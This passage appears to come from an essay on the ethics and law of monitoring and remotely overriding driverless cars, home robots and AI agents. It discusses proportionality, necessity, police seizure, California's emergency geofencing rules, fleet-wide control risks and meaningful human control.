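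### What "narrow" and "wide" mean

These authors all speak of "narrow" proportionality, but they mean different things by it.

| Account | "Narrow" proportionality | "Broad" or "wide" proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Macnish | Weighs benefits against harms and leaves necessity aside: simply proportionality | "Broad" adds the search for a milder method: proportionality and necessity together |
| Thomsen | Compares the measure with no surveillance: simply proportionality | "Wide" compares it with every alternative, including no surveillance: a form of necessity |
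| Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen | Covers harm to people who are liable: proportionality towards wrongdoers | "Wide" covers harm to people who are not liable: proportionality towards bystanders |

A company that weighed the harm to innocent passengers could claim that its cameras satisfy "wide proportionality", even if it never considered an alternative to the cameras.

### Clips or continuous recording

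Surveillance can be proportionate but fail the test of necessity. Suppose that over a year, a robotaxi company's triggered clips would do 8 units of good and 3 of bad, and continuous recording would do 10 of good and 7 of bad. Both designs are proportionate on Thomsen's definition, because each does more good than bad. But continuous recording fails necessity, because the clips have a larger surplus of good over bad (5 units rather than 3).

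This verdict assumes that the clips achieve the aim "about as well", although they produce only 8 of the 10 units of good. A traditional reading of necessity rules out a harsher method only if a milder one is at least as likely to succeed. McMahan (2015), in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, argues that this is too strict. He imagines a woman who can stop a murderer either by killing him or by disabling him harmlessly, though disabling him will leave her with a painful bruise. Killing him would protect her more completely, but it is plainly unnecessary.

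McMahan's method makes necessity a matter of proportionality at the margin. He takes the milder option as the default, then asks whether the extra harm of the other option is proportionate to the extra good. For the woman, the extra harm is a man's death and the extra good is avoiding a bruise. By moving from clips to continuous recording, the company would add 2 units of good and 4 units of bad.

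Thomsen goes further and argues that a proper necessity condition makes a separate proportionality condition redundant:

1. Necessity requires the option with the best balance of good over bad.
2. One of the options is no surveillance, which counts as zero good and zero bad.
3. An option that passes the necessity condition must therefore do at least as much good as bad.
4. Proportionality requires nothing more than that.

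In the 2019 draft, Thomsen concludes that only a necessity condition is needed, though proportionality remains useful as a quick first filter. In the abstract of the published version, Thomsen instead concludes in favour of "wide" proportionality. The change is mostly in terminology, since Thomsen already treats wide proportionality in the draft as a suitably designed necessity condition.

The argument works for the original numbers only because "no surveillance" is one of the options in the second premise. Suppose that clips did 4 units of good and 6 of harm, and continuous recording did 5 of good and 9 of harm. A manager comparing only camera systems would choose the clips, although they do more harm than good. The proportionality condition and Thomsen's version of necessity would both rule out the clips, but an ordinary search for the mildest camera system would not.

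In a more unusual objection, the philosopher Seth Lazar imagines an attacker who is about to break a man's wrist. The man is standing on a pressure pad that will kill the attacker if he stays on it and put the attacker in hospital for a year if he steps off. Stepping off is less harmful, so it meets the necessity requirement, but Lazar says a year in hospital is still out of proportion to a broken wrist. Thomsen replies that stepping off doesn't harm the attacker compared with the only alternative, which is death. The problem seldom arises for cameras, because a company can usually leave them off.

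The best reply to Thomsen challenges his fourth premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), the good achieved by harming someone who isn't liable must substantially outweigh the harm, because the person still has a right not to be harmed. If bystanders have a comparable right against being recorded, the benefits may have to be two or three times the harms. The table shows the surplus or deficit when the harms in the original example count once, twice or three times.

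| Design | Harms count once | Harms count twice | Harms count three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recording | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Triggered clips | +5 | +2 | −1 |
| Continuous recording | +3 | −4 | −11 |

If the benefits must be three times the harms, even the clips are disproportionate, although they have the best unweighted balance. An option can therefore satisfy Thomsen's necessity condition without being proportionate, so the proportionality condition isn't redundant.

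Thomsen could reply by using the heavier weights in the necessity condition too. "No recording" would then score best in the last column, and necessity would again give the same answer as proportionality. This reply is logically sound, but someone must first decide whether a bystander's privacy counts once or three times. Proportionality requires that same judgement, so Thomsen's necessity condition would include it rather than replace it. Asking the two questions separately is also useful in practice, because people choosing between products tend to forget the option of buying none.

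A separate difficulty with necessity is deciding how widely to search for alternatives. For example, the company might save more lives by spending its camera budget on better brakes. Thomsen finds it persuasive that alternatives serving similar ends should count, but warns that without some limit, the necessity condition would require the company to do whatever produces the best results overall.

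### Reasonable belief or fact

All these calculations depend on effects that nobody knows in advance. Thomsen gives the example of a woman called Sneaky, who behaves so strangely that any reasonable, well-informed observer would think she was probably involved in serious mischief. If she were, moderate surveillance would reveal it and be proportionate. In fact she is innocent, and her behaviour results from coincidences and a slightly neurotic character.

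Thomsen judges the proportionality of surveillance by the facts. On his view, watching Sneaky is disproportionate because there is no mischief to discover. The observer isn't to blame for a reasonable mistake, but that doesn't make the surveillance proportionate. Others would say it was proportionate, because people can act only on the evidence they have and proportionality should reflect the probabilities they face. Thomsen accepts that informed people can disagree on this, and says that his other arguments don't depend on it.

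The case of Jenny Paton's family in Poole came close to a real-life Sneaky, since the council eventually accepted that the family had qualified for the school place. On Thomsen's view, the surveillance could hardly have been proportionate even if the council had considered every alternative and completed the forms perfectly. If reasonable belief is the standard, careful preparation would have strengthened the council's case, though watching the children would still have been hard to defend.

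The philosopher Helen Frowe has proposed a compromise for self-defence, in which the defender's beliefs settle whether an act is permissible and the facts settle whether the attacker is liable. Steinhoff, in *Helen Frowe's "Practical Account of Self-Defence"*, rejects the common complaint that fact-based accounts of permissibility give no guidance at the moment of decision. Such accounts can at least give someone a reason to look again. A remote supervisor who cares only about having a reasonable suspicion can stop checking once the suspicion is reasonable, but one who cares about the truth has a reason to check another camera.

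The choice also affects what Sneaky is owed afterwards. If she was wronged, she has a claim to an explanation and to have the recordings deleted, even though nobody is to blame. Someone who judges by reasonable belief can reach the same conclusion for a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people think those harmed as the lesser evil are owed compensation, even when harming them was permissible.

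The San Mateo case is harder because the boys did more than look odd. The encyclopedia discusses a prankster who points a realistic fake gun at someone and shouts a threat. Some philosophers hold that the prankster becomes liable to defensive force by culpably creating the appearance of danger. David Clark argues that the prankster isn't liable, but loses the right to complain or to claim compensation. Either view would weaken the boys' complaint about the live video if they were to blame for making the toy look real, but it isn't clear that they were. Even if they couldn't complain about being watched, that wouldn't settle what the company could then do to the car, since a false alarm is more dangerous when it leads to a stop.

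### When the target is a machine

In San Mateo the supposed threat came from passengers. Often, though, a company monitors a car because the car itself may fail, and a machine can't be guilty of anything. In the debate over self-defence, Judith Jarvis Thomson based liability on causing harm, whether or not the person is at fault. Critics objected that a falling stone would then be violating someone's rights, which they found absurd. Like the stone, a car with a faulty sensor is not at fault, and reading its fault codes does not wrong it.

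But everyone the cameras record is then a bystander, so Macnish's discount for wrongdoers no longer applies. For harm to people who aren't liable, he uses a separate principle, modelled on the protection of civilians in war. The watcher may not target them, and any incidental harm must be proportionate and minimised. Passengers in a faulty car therefore have a stronger claim to privacy than the suspected shoplifters in his examples.

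Thomsen's account needs no adjustment to cover autonomous systems, because it never required a guilty party. Writing about the pandemic, Thomsen notes that "a pathogen is not a moral agent" and sees no reason why the source of a threat should matter if its size is the same. A runaway lorry would therefore justify as much monitoring as a reckless driver who threatened the same harm. But Thomsen also allows for giving less weight to harms suffered by a wrongdoer, in which case the reckless driver could be watched more closely than innocent passengers in the lorry, even if the danger were equal.

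For Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen, the purpose of each camera would matter most. An outward-facing camera usually films pedestrians because the car has to avoid hitting them, and the company has no interest in who they are. If the company later searches the footage to find out where a particular pedestrian went, the intrusion becomes intentional and needs a stronger justification. When a cabin camera is used to detect unbuckled seat belts, the intrusion on innocent passengers is intentional from the start. A camera that checks whether a door has jammed films them only as a side effect, and blurring their faces would reduce the harm without making the camera less useful.

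Even if the machine is innocent, the people who deploy it may still be liable. The encyclopedia describes a careful driver with a well-maintained car who loses control through no fault of her own and is about to kill someone. McMahan holds that she is liable to defensive harm because she knowingly chose a risky activity, while those who think liability requires blame disagree. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, calls such people "minimally responsible" threateners, who bear some responsibility for a wrongful threat but not enough to be culpable.

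A company that puts thousands of driverless cars on the road is more like that driver than like a passenger or a pedestrian. If McMahan is right, it has a weaker complaint about intrusion than they do. An investigator looking into a fault should therefore start with the company's test results and software records, and watch the cabin video only if those don't explain what happened. Similarly, when an AI agent pays the wrong invoice, it makes sense for the provider to examine the agent's commands and error messages before reading the emails of people who never chose to deal with an agent.

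## When taking control of a machine is proportionate

A remote supervisor who watches a driverless car learns about the people inside it. A supervisor who stops the car also changes where they go, may keep them somewhere they did not choose, and can cause an accident.

Stopping a vehicle remotely can cause an accident, a risk that is easy to overlook because stopping seems cautious. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a case from October 2023, when a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet as it pulled over. Its own software made it pull over, but a remote command to do so could have caused the same harm. Sudden braking can also be dangerous. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the driverless-car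 crashes that companies reported to California from 2018 to 2022, and federal regulators investigated Cruise for braking too hard until it corrected its software.

Monitoring can be more intrusive than an override. Most people would probably prefer a two-minute halt on an empty street to a permanent recording of a private conversation. Monitoring and overriding need separate justifications because they do different kinds of harm.

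### Search and seizure

American constitutional law already distinguishes a search, which intrudes on someone's privacy, from a seizure, which restrains a person or takes control of their property. The Fourth Amendment covers both. A traffic stop is a seizure because the police compel the driver to halt. In her 2019 essay *Automated Seizures*, the law professor Elizabeth Joh considered what would happen to this law once nobody drives the car and the police no longer have to chase it. She noted that people were already discussing automated stops as a desirable police tool.

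Pearl's *The Fourth Amendment in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, which draws on Joh's earlier article, sets out what evidence the police would need to stop or search a car. For a brief stop they need reasonable suspicion, meaning specific and objective grounds that amount to more than a hunch but can fall well short of making a crime more likely than not. To search the car without a warrant they generally need probable cause, meaning stronger grounds for believing that it contains evidence or contraband. The law therefore treats a brief stop as the lesser intrusion. This makes sense when an officer is standing beside the car and can end the stop within minutes, but less sense when a distant supervisor strands a passenger on a motorway.

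Remote stops might make policing safer. Passengers cannot flee in a car they cannot steer, and Pearl, citing Joh, suggests that officers may commit fewer unjustified shootings if they can gather information before they approach. But that information can be wrong. In San Mateo, the officers had live reports from inside the car, and the reports were mistaken about the gun.

A remote stop also denies passengers an option that drivers have, which is to continue to a well-lit place before stopping if they doubt that the car behind belongs to the police. Slashdot's *When Should Cops Be Allowed To Take Control of Self-Driving Cars?* raised the question of whether passengers should be able to override a police command. A general right to refuse would make remote stops useless against anyone dangerous, but passengers could reasonably insist on speaking to someone who can confirm that the command is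 genuine.

### Does an unlocked car hold its passengers?

In *Brendlin v. California* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a traffic stop seizes the passengers as well as the driver, because a reasonable passenger would not feel free to leave without the officers' permission. The San Mateo boys apparently did not know the police were involved until officers confronted them. From then on, the police had clearly seized them, whether or not the doors were locked.

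The minutes before that are harder to classify. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), a case about a driver who crashed into a police roadblock, the court held that the police seize someone when they end that person's freedom of movement by means they apply intentionally. If the police asked Waymo to disable the car, the same reasoning might cover the passengers, even if they thought it had broken down. The police could reply that passengers who can open the door and walk away still have their freedom of movement.

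If Waymo acted entirely on its own initiative, the Fourth Amendment did not apply until the police took over. A passenger can still sue a private company for false imprisonment, but the claim normally fails if the passenger knew of a safe way out.

Ethically, whether passengers have a real chance to leave matters more than whether the doors are locked. An unlocked door lets them leave safely in a shopping centre car park in the afternoon, but not in the fast lane of a motorway. The San Mateo boys could apparently leave, but the ruse denied them the information they needed to decide whether to. This partly restrained them, and it needed better evidence than an honest stop in the same place would have. If Waymo had good reason to believe that they had a gun, deceiving them for a few minutes was probably defensible, because the truth might have provoked them to use it. An open container of alcohol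 would not have justified the same deception.

### From a message to permanent disablement

To apply the necessity test, a supervisor needs to know which interventions are milder than others. The table lists seven, roughly from least to most intrusive, with proposed requirements for evidence, authority and speed for each.

| Intervention | Evidence | Authority | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message on the screen | Any plausible sign of a problem | The system's own software | Immediate |
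| Voice call | A specific alarm about this trip | A remote supervisor | Within seconds |
| Refusal of a new trip | A recorded breach of the rules, or a fault that nobody has repaired | The company, which must give reasons and hear an appeal | Before the next trip |
| Rerouting | A credible report of danger on the route | A supervisor, or an emergency official who closes an area | Within a minute or two |
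| Safe stop | An alarm that passes the rule below, normally after a call | A supervisor; police who order it also need reasonable suspicion | Seconds if someone is in danger, otherwise at the next safe place |
| Remote driving | Confirmation that the car cannot move itself and should not stay where it is | A qualified remote driver | As slowly as safety allows |
| Permanent disablement | Proof of a serious danger that neither repair nor a temporary stop would remove | A regulator or court that has heard the owner | Days or weeks, with a temporary stop meanwhile |

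A message needs little evidence because the passenger can ignore it. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving similarly distinguished between a car that warns a tired driver and one that will not start until the driver has rested. The commission welcomed warnings but criticized binding commands, and suggested that such commands might need a decision by the legislature. It compared them to a care robot that forces patients to take their medicine. The comparison is weak for a tired driver, who endangers other people, but it fits better when a company ends a robotaxi ride because an adult has unbuckled a seat belt.

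A voice call is more intrusive, because a stranger speaks into a space that feels private, but it can resolve many alarms in seconds. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires driverless passenger vehicles to have a two-way link that support staff can use to talk to passengers when a failure or other condition endangers someone or prevents the vehicle from working as intended. A company there can therefore rarely argue that it had no way to ask the passengers.

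The order of some of these interventions can change with the situation. A detour to an unknown destination may frighten a passenger more than a stop outside their home, but a stop in a tunnel is worse than almost any detour. Remote driving normally ranks above a safe stop because it puts a distant person in charge of a moving vehicle, over a connection that may fail. But if the car has stopped on a railway line, driving it a few metres remotely is better than leaving it there.

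The commission's rule 19 requires a vehicle to reach a "safe condition" without human help in an emergency, and calls for a common definition of it. That definition would have to change for other machines. If a home robot is lifting someone out of a bath, cutting its power could make it drop them, so a safe stop means setting the person down first. An AI agent that is moving a company's files should finish or reverse the current transfer, since stopping partway could leave some files missing.

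### A rule for uncertain alarms

Supervisors seldom know whether an alarm is true. A simple rule is to intervene only if

*p × H ≥ C*

where *p* is the chance that the alarm is true, *H* is the harm that the stop would prevent if it is, and *C* is the harm that the stop itself does.

Suppose a company receives 100 alarms, of which 10 are real, and that stopping a car prevents 5 units of harm when the alarm is real. Stopping all 100 cars would prevent 50 units of harm. If each stop causes 0.3 units of harm on a quiet street and 2 units on a motorway, the 100 stops would cause 30 units on the quiet street, which passes the rule, and 200 on the motorway, which fails it. The alarms are equally reliable in both places, but the chance that an alarm is real must be at least 6% to justify a stop on the quiet street and at least 40% on the motorway.

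A stop that passes the rule is proportionate, but it may still be unnecessary. Suppose the company calls the passengers first, and each call counts as 0.05 units of harm. The calls clear up 80 of the 90 false alarms, which leaves 20 cars to stop. The delay makes one of the 10 stops for real alarms come too late, so the company prevents 45 units of harm instead of 50.

| Policy | Harm prevented | Harm from calls | Harm from stops | Net result |
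|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street, stop at once | 50 | 0 | 30 | +20 |
| Quiet street, call first | 45 | 5 | 6 | +34 |
| Motorway, stop at once | 50 | 0 | 200 | −150 |
| Motorway, call first | 45 | 5 | 40 | 0 |

On the quiet street, stopping at once would prevent 5 more units of harm than calling first, but would cause 19 more. By McMahan's marginal test, the company should call first. That would change if the delay made the company too late in four or more of the 10 real cases, or if the call created danger, for example by warning an armed passenger. If nobody answers, that is further evidence that something is wrong, and the supervisor can raise *p*.

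The case for calling first is stronger if harm to innocent people carries extra weight. If harm to passengers in the 90 false alarms counts double, immediate stops on the quiet street would do 57 units of harm and fail the rule, while calling first would still come out 26.5 units ahead.

The harm of a stop must include its likely consequences. If a supervisor stops a car so that armed officers can surround it, the chance that they will shoot someone belongs in *C*. This risk was probably the largest part of *C* at San Mateo.

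Estimating *p* requires a record of how often similar alarms were true, and that record can go out of date. Pearl gives the example of cars that drive themselves on some roads but sometimes need a human to take over. Seeing someone text in the driver's seat gives an officer good grounds for suspicion while such cars are rare, but much weaker grounds once they are common, because the car may well be driving itself. A seat-belt or weapon detector could similarly lose its value if passengers' habits changed.

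Police who rely on a company's alarm also need to know its error rate. Pearl explains that a tip can justify a stop if it is reliable enough, which depends on the informant's honesty, past accuracy and source of knowledge. A supervisor who has watched live video has a better source than most anonymous callers. But a supervisor who is only passing on a software alarm that is right one time in 10 should tell the police that. American courts allow for reasonable mistakes of fact, so the San Mateo stop was not unlawful just because the gun turned out to be a toy.

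The rule should not be the only limit on the police. Stopping a car with nobody inside does little harm and detains no one, so the rule might allow it on very weak evidence. Pearl considers an unoccupied car sitting low on its wheels, which could be carrying drugs or a professor's books. Pearl argues that a stop on this evidence alone would violate the Fourth Amendment, even though criminals will probably exploit the difficulty of stopping such cars. The police should need suspicion of a particular vehicle even when a stop would do little harm, because they could otherwise use easy remote stops to check very large numbers of vehicles.

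### California's emergency rules

California has required driverless-car companies to build in several kinds of override. California (2024) added section 38751 to its Vehicle Code, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted matching regulations in April 2026. Under these rules, companies must pass an official's geofencing message on to their fleets within two minutes and answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Police and firefighters must also have access to any manual override in an emergency.

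Four months before the DMV adopted its rules, a power cut in San Francisco showed why California wanted them. During the cut, on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California Assembly. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally. The new rules would have shortened the wait for an answer, but they set no deadline for moving the car. The two-minute limit likewise applies only to instructing the fleet to leave, and the cars may take longer to do so.

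Officials may use the geofencing power only in an emergency, which the statute defines as a sudden, unexpected event that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. Dispatchers, police officers and first responders can send a geofencing message. Because the definition includes property, the threatened damage could be minor, and the statute sets no maximum area. Still, most people affected will only have to take a detour, which is a small burden compared with the benefit of keeping a street clear for an ambulance.

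The power to stop a particular car is less clearly defined. The statute requires remote staff to be able to immobilise a car, or move it as an emergency official directs, but it does not say when an official may ask for this. Police could therefore try to use the emergency line to stop a suspect in an ordinary investigation. The Fourth Amendment would still apply to them, but the person answering the phone could not easily check whether they had complied with it. A better rule would limit such requests to emergencies, and require officers in other cases to state their grounds.

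These provisions barely address passengers. The California DMV says that any driverless car already inside a closed area must leave it, which could take a passenger away from their home or from a child they are picking up. The statute does not require the company to explain the diversion or offer to let the passenger out, although the company could usually do either.

The statute requires each geofencing message to state an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and lets officials extend it where necessary. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the department changed its draft to match the statute. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, had asked for this change because some road restrictions last for days while other roads can reopen before emergency crews leave. Flexible periods are therefore reasonable, but without a maximum, officials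 could keep extending a closure out of caution. Requiring a second official to approve any extension beyond a day would reduce this risk without slowing the first response.

Review is the weakest part of the scheme. The DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars enter a closed area, but section 38751 does not require anyone to check whether the official had a good reason to close it. Companies must report some immobilisations, but the definition covers only cars that get stuck in an active traffic lane and need someone to retrieve or drive them, so a stop in a car park, like the one in San Mateo, would not count.

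The final rules also omit a safeguard for emergency crews that was in an earlier draft, which required a signal on the outside of the car to show when it would remain stopped. The DMV removed this requirement after the industry objected, and SFMTA argued that the change made emergency work more dangerous. Its concern is reasonable, since the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian had stopped first.

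### Control of whole fleets

A mistaken command to a whole fleet does more harm than the same mistake repeated in scattered cars, because vehicles that stop together can block each other and the emergency services. In rule 13, the German commission considered the extreme case of a central system controlling all motor vehicles, much as in rail or air transport. It could not say whether this would ever be possible or sensible, but called it "ethically questionable" to the extent that the system cannot safely rule out total surveillance of road users and manipulation of the vehicles.

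Read literally, rule 13 sets a standard that probably no connected system can meet, since nobody can rule out manipulation completely. But the commission says elsewhere that society's dependence on vulnerable systems can be justified in utilitarian terms while the risks are low. It also says that gains in convenience and road safety could not justify central control that destroyed people's freedom to travel unobserved. The most plausible reading is that benefits can justify some loss of privacy and some risk of attack, but not total surveillance.

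California's geofencing power is much narrower than the system in rule 13. An official can temporarily keep driverless fleets out of an area, but cannot direct every journey or steer human drivers. A company's power over its own fleet is closer to what the commission feared, because the company knows where every car is and can direct all of them, although its passengers can still choose another way to travel.

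The Norwegian public transport operator Ruter found that a manufacturer can have such power over vehicles it has sold. In 2025, Ruter tested a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL inside a mountain, which isolated them from outside signals. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, the buses' cameras could not transmit video because they had no internet connection. But Yutong could access its bus through a mobile connection to update software and diagnose faults. This included access to the control system for the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable.

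The test shows that checking a machine for surveillance does not establish who can control it. Yutong's bus posed a risk of being stopped remotely, even though it posed no risk of remote video surveillance. Ruter did not report that anyone had stopped the bus remotely or that Yutong had tried to.

Yutong disputed the finding. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company called remote control "technically impossible" and said that it installs updates only with the operator's approval and that the updates do not affect vehicle control. Ruter's account is better evidence of what the connection permits, because Ruter examined the bus. Yutong may be sincere in promising to ask for approval, but it keeps its access to the bus either way.

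Ruter's response did not depend on trusting the manufacturer. The bus had only one connection between its critical functions and the outside world, so Ruter could easily isolate the bus. It began introducing mechanisms to delay incoming signals and inspect updates before they reach the bus, developed firewalls to keep control local, and planned stricter security requirements for future purchases. Singapore's transport authority said that its 20 Yutong buses could not be updated remotely, according to RSIS (2026). The Dutch bus could not be either. This closes one route to remote control, but someone must then visit each vehicle to install a safety correction.

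### Abuse and attack

Anyone who gains access to an override channel can use it, including a dishonest employee, an official with a bad motive or a criminal. A RAND report quoted by Slashdot warned of abuses if control over automated vehicles and personal details about their occupants "were not tightly controlled". Access to both is especially dangerous because a stalker who knows that a particular person is in a car, and can also stop it, can choose where to confront them.

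Some attacks need no technical skill. In 2023, activists immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cones worked because the cars were designed to stop when something seemed wrong. A company that makes its cars stop more readily may therefore make them easier for attackers to immobilise.

California requires companies to certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for defending against cyberattacks and "false vehicle control commands". But its geofencing law allows officials to use any commonly available method of communication, and does not specify how a company should verify the sender. Staff have only two minutes to act, which leaves little time to investigate a suspicious message. Companies and officials could solve much of this problem by agreeing on secure credentials in advance, since the law gives a company 30 business days to set up the arrangement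 with each new official.

The risk of attack counts against having the channel even if no attack ever happens. Suppose that calling first on quiet streets produces the earlier example's 34 units of net benefit every year, and that an attacker who seized the channel could stop 3,000 cars on busy roads, at 2 units of harm each. An attack would do 6,000 units of harm, so the channel would do more harm than good on average if the yearly chance of an attack exceeded about 0.6%. If the cars accepted stop commands for no more than 50 vehicles at a time, and staff could shut the channel before a second batch, an attack would do only 100 units of harm. The channel would then be worth having unless the yearly chance of an attack exceeded 34%.

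Protection against attack can conflict with the need for speed. Ruter can delay and inspect a software update because a bus rarely needs one within minutes, but the same delay could make an emergency stop useless. Companies should therefore handle the two separately. A fast channel could carry stop commands for a few cars and temporary orders to avoid an area, while software updates, fleet-wide stops and permanent disablement could require approval from a second person. If a software fault made the whole fleet dangerous, getting that approval would take some time, so the company would need a second person on duty whenever its cars were on the road.

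## What it means to preserve human agency

Human agency can mean the self-determination of the people a machine serves or affects, the effective control of the person supervising it, or the public's power to decide how society uses such machines. Requiring a second person to approve a fleet-wide stop preserves human agency in only one of these senses.

### Self-determination, control and public choice

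Self-determination is people's control over their own lives, including where they travel, who may watch them and what happens to their belongings. A supervisor has effective control if they can understand what the machine is doing and change it in time. The public decides larger questions, such as whether driverless cars may operate in a city, through elections, legislatures, regulators and courts.

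A measure can protect one form of human agency and reduce another. If a robotaxi had a switch that turned off the cabin camera, passengers would gain self-determination because they could decide whether to be watched. But if the camera was off, a supervisor who received an alarm about an unconscious passenger couldn't see them.

A company might keep secret the conditions that make its cars stop. This would help its supervisors keep control, because pranksters like the activists with traffic cones would find it harder to trigger a stop, but the public could not debate conditions it had never seen. Rule 12 of the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving suggests a partial solution. It says that guidance on programming automated vehicles should be as transparent as possible and that a qualified independent body should review it. Such a body could read the stopping conditions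 in full, even if the published version left out details pranksters could exploit.

The public's power can also reduce self-determination. A legislature might require everyone to travel in driverless cars because they crash less often. Even if it did so after a long debate and a free vote, people who wanted to drive would lose that choice. In rule 6, the commission accepts that introducing highly automated driving may be an ethical duty if it would prevent harm. But it calls a legal obligation to use fully automated transport "ethically questionable" if it means submitting to technological imperatives, and rejects degrading a person to a "mere network element".

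Rule 6 applies equally if driverless transport becomes unavoidable in practice, even if no law requires it. This could happen if insurers made human driving unaffordable and a town's ordinary taxis and buses disappeared. Whether people in that position could meaningfully consent to the cameras is a separate problem.

Under the rule, compulsion is only questionable, and only under a vague condition, so the rule is weaker than its best-known phrase suggests. Rule 4, under which the law should balance each person's freedom of choice against the freedom and safety of others, helps to interpret it. On this reading, closing a city centre to human drivers could be acceptable if people could still walk, cycle or take a bus, and if passengers in driverless cars chose their own destinations. If a central system also decided when and where passengers travelled, they would be much closer to being network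 elements.

### Meaningful human control

The most developed account of a supervisor's agency comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the British organisation Article 36 campaigned for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to turn this phrase into design requirements for engineers. They point out that a person can take part in a process without controlling it. For example, someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has too little information and too few options to control the process.

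Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with agoraphobia may see a strong reason to go outside and help a stranger, but the phobia stops them from acting on it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions from this.

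The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Besides giving correct results, the system must be able to give a different result when the facts are different. For example, an image classifier that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies failed this condition because it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

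For an alarm that reports guns in a robotaxi, tracking would require two things:

- If a passenger had a real gun, the alarm would report it.
- If a passenger had only a toy, the alarm would not report a gun.

An alarm that responded only to the shape of a gun would meet the first requirement and fail the second. The condition allows some errors, up to a threshold that depends on the purpose. It applies to the operators and their screens as well as the software. In San Mateo, someone at Waymo was watching live and still reported a firearm, so the whole arrangement failed to track the difference, whatever the software did.

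Engineers can sometimes satisfy the tracking condition by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control on a road that keeps cyclists in a separate lane.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That responsibility may go back to an earlier decision. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

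The same person must understand what the system can do and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think that only commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Similarly, a robotaxi company's engineers might know that an alarm is right only one time in 10 but leave the decision to supervisors, who accept responsibility but have never seen that figure. Displaying the error rate next to each alarm would be a simple way to correct this.

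A system can meet both conditions and still be used for wrongdoing. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack, the weapon does what the commander wants and it is clear who is responsible. A supervisor who perfectly understands a car's software might likewise stop the car to harass the passenger. Meaningful human control therefore does not replace the passenger's self-determination or public rules about when supervisors may intervene.

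### What carries over from weapons

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) start from the main objections to autonomous weapons and derive three roles that people must keep.

A person must be a "fail-safe actor" who prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive damage, because machines and people make different mistakes. Researchers have made image-recognition systems mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. So a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers on average could still make a disastrous one that a soldier would have noticed. This argument applies almost unchanged to driverless cars and home robots, as long as the supervisor can notice the mistake and act in time, which is an empirical question.

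A person must also be an "accountability attractor", someone whom a court can hold criminally responsible. War crimes require intent or knowledge, but if a weapon unexpectedly attacks civilians, the commander can say nobody could have predicted it, and the engineers and manufacturer can point to their limited roles. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that compensation from the state would not replace criminal responsibility, because criminal law also declares the act wrong.

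Their argument is less compelling for civilian accidents, most of which are not crimes. The German commission applies the principles of product liability to damage caused by automated driving, so the manufacturer or operator can be liable. Insisting on holding an individual responsible could even be unfair, since the easiest person to blame is often a remote supervisor who had seconds to decide.

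Finally, a person must be a "moral agency enactor", which means that a human, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, physical integrity and property in war. The argument is based on human dignity: if a machine selects someone to kill, nobody has considered that person as a person. A remote stop that is likely to end in an armed confrontation raises a similar concern, so a human should decide whether to order it.

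This role would be far too broad if it applied to all property in civilian life, because a person would have to decide each time a home robot moved a chair. A narrower version would reserve for humans the decisions that could seriously harm people or exclude them for a long time. A person should therefore decide whether to ban someone from a robotaxi service for life, but software can refuse to start the car until the passengers fasten their seat belts. In a crash there is no time to ask anyone, and the commission accepts in rule 8 that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical dispute. People therefore have to make their decisions earlier, when engineers design the car to avoid such situations.

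Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject a single level of control for every weapon. Having commanders exercise control only when planning an attack may be enough for a fixed target, but not for Israel's Harpy NG, which can search an area for enemy radar for up to nine hours, during which civilians may arrive. But a ban on all autonomy would prohibit systems that have drawn little objection, such as those that shoot down incoming shells. Amoroso and Tamburrini recommend strict human control by default, with exceptions that states agree on for particular weapons and uses.

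Civilian regulators could easily adopt this approach. They might start by requiring a person to approve every purchase an AI agent makes, and later exempt groceries below a fixed price if the records showed few problems.

### Overseeing an AI agent before it acts

Approving every step is impractical when an agent takes dozens of steps an hour. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group whose agent sorts her messages, drafts replies and arranges meetings. The agent saves her little work if she approves each action, but if she only reviews general patterns afterwards, she may discover a problem too late to prevent the harm.

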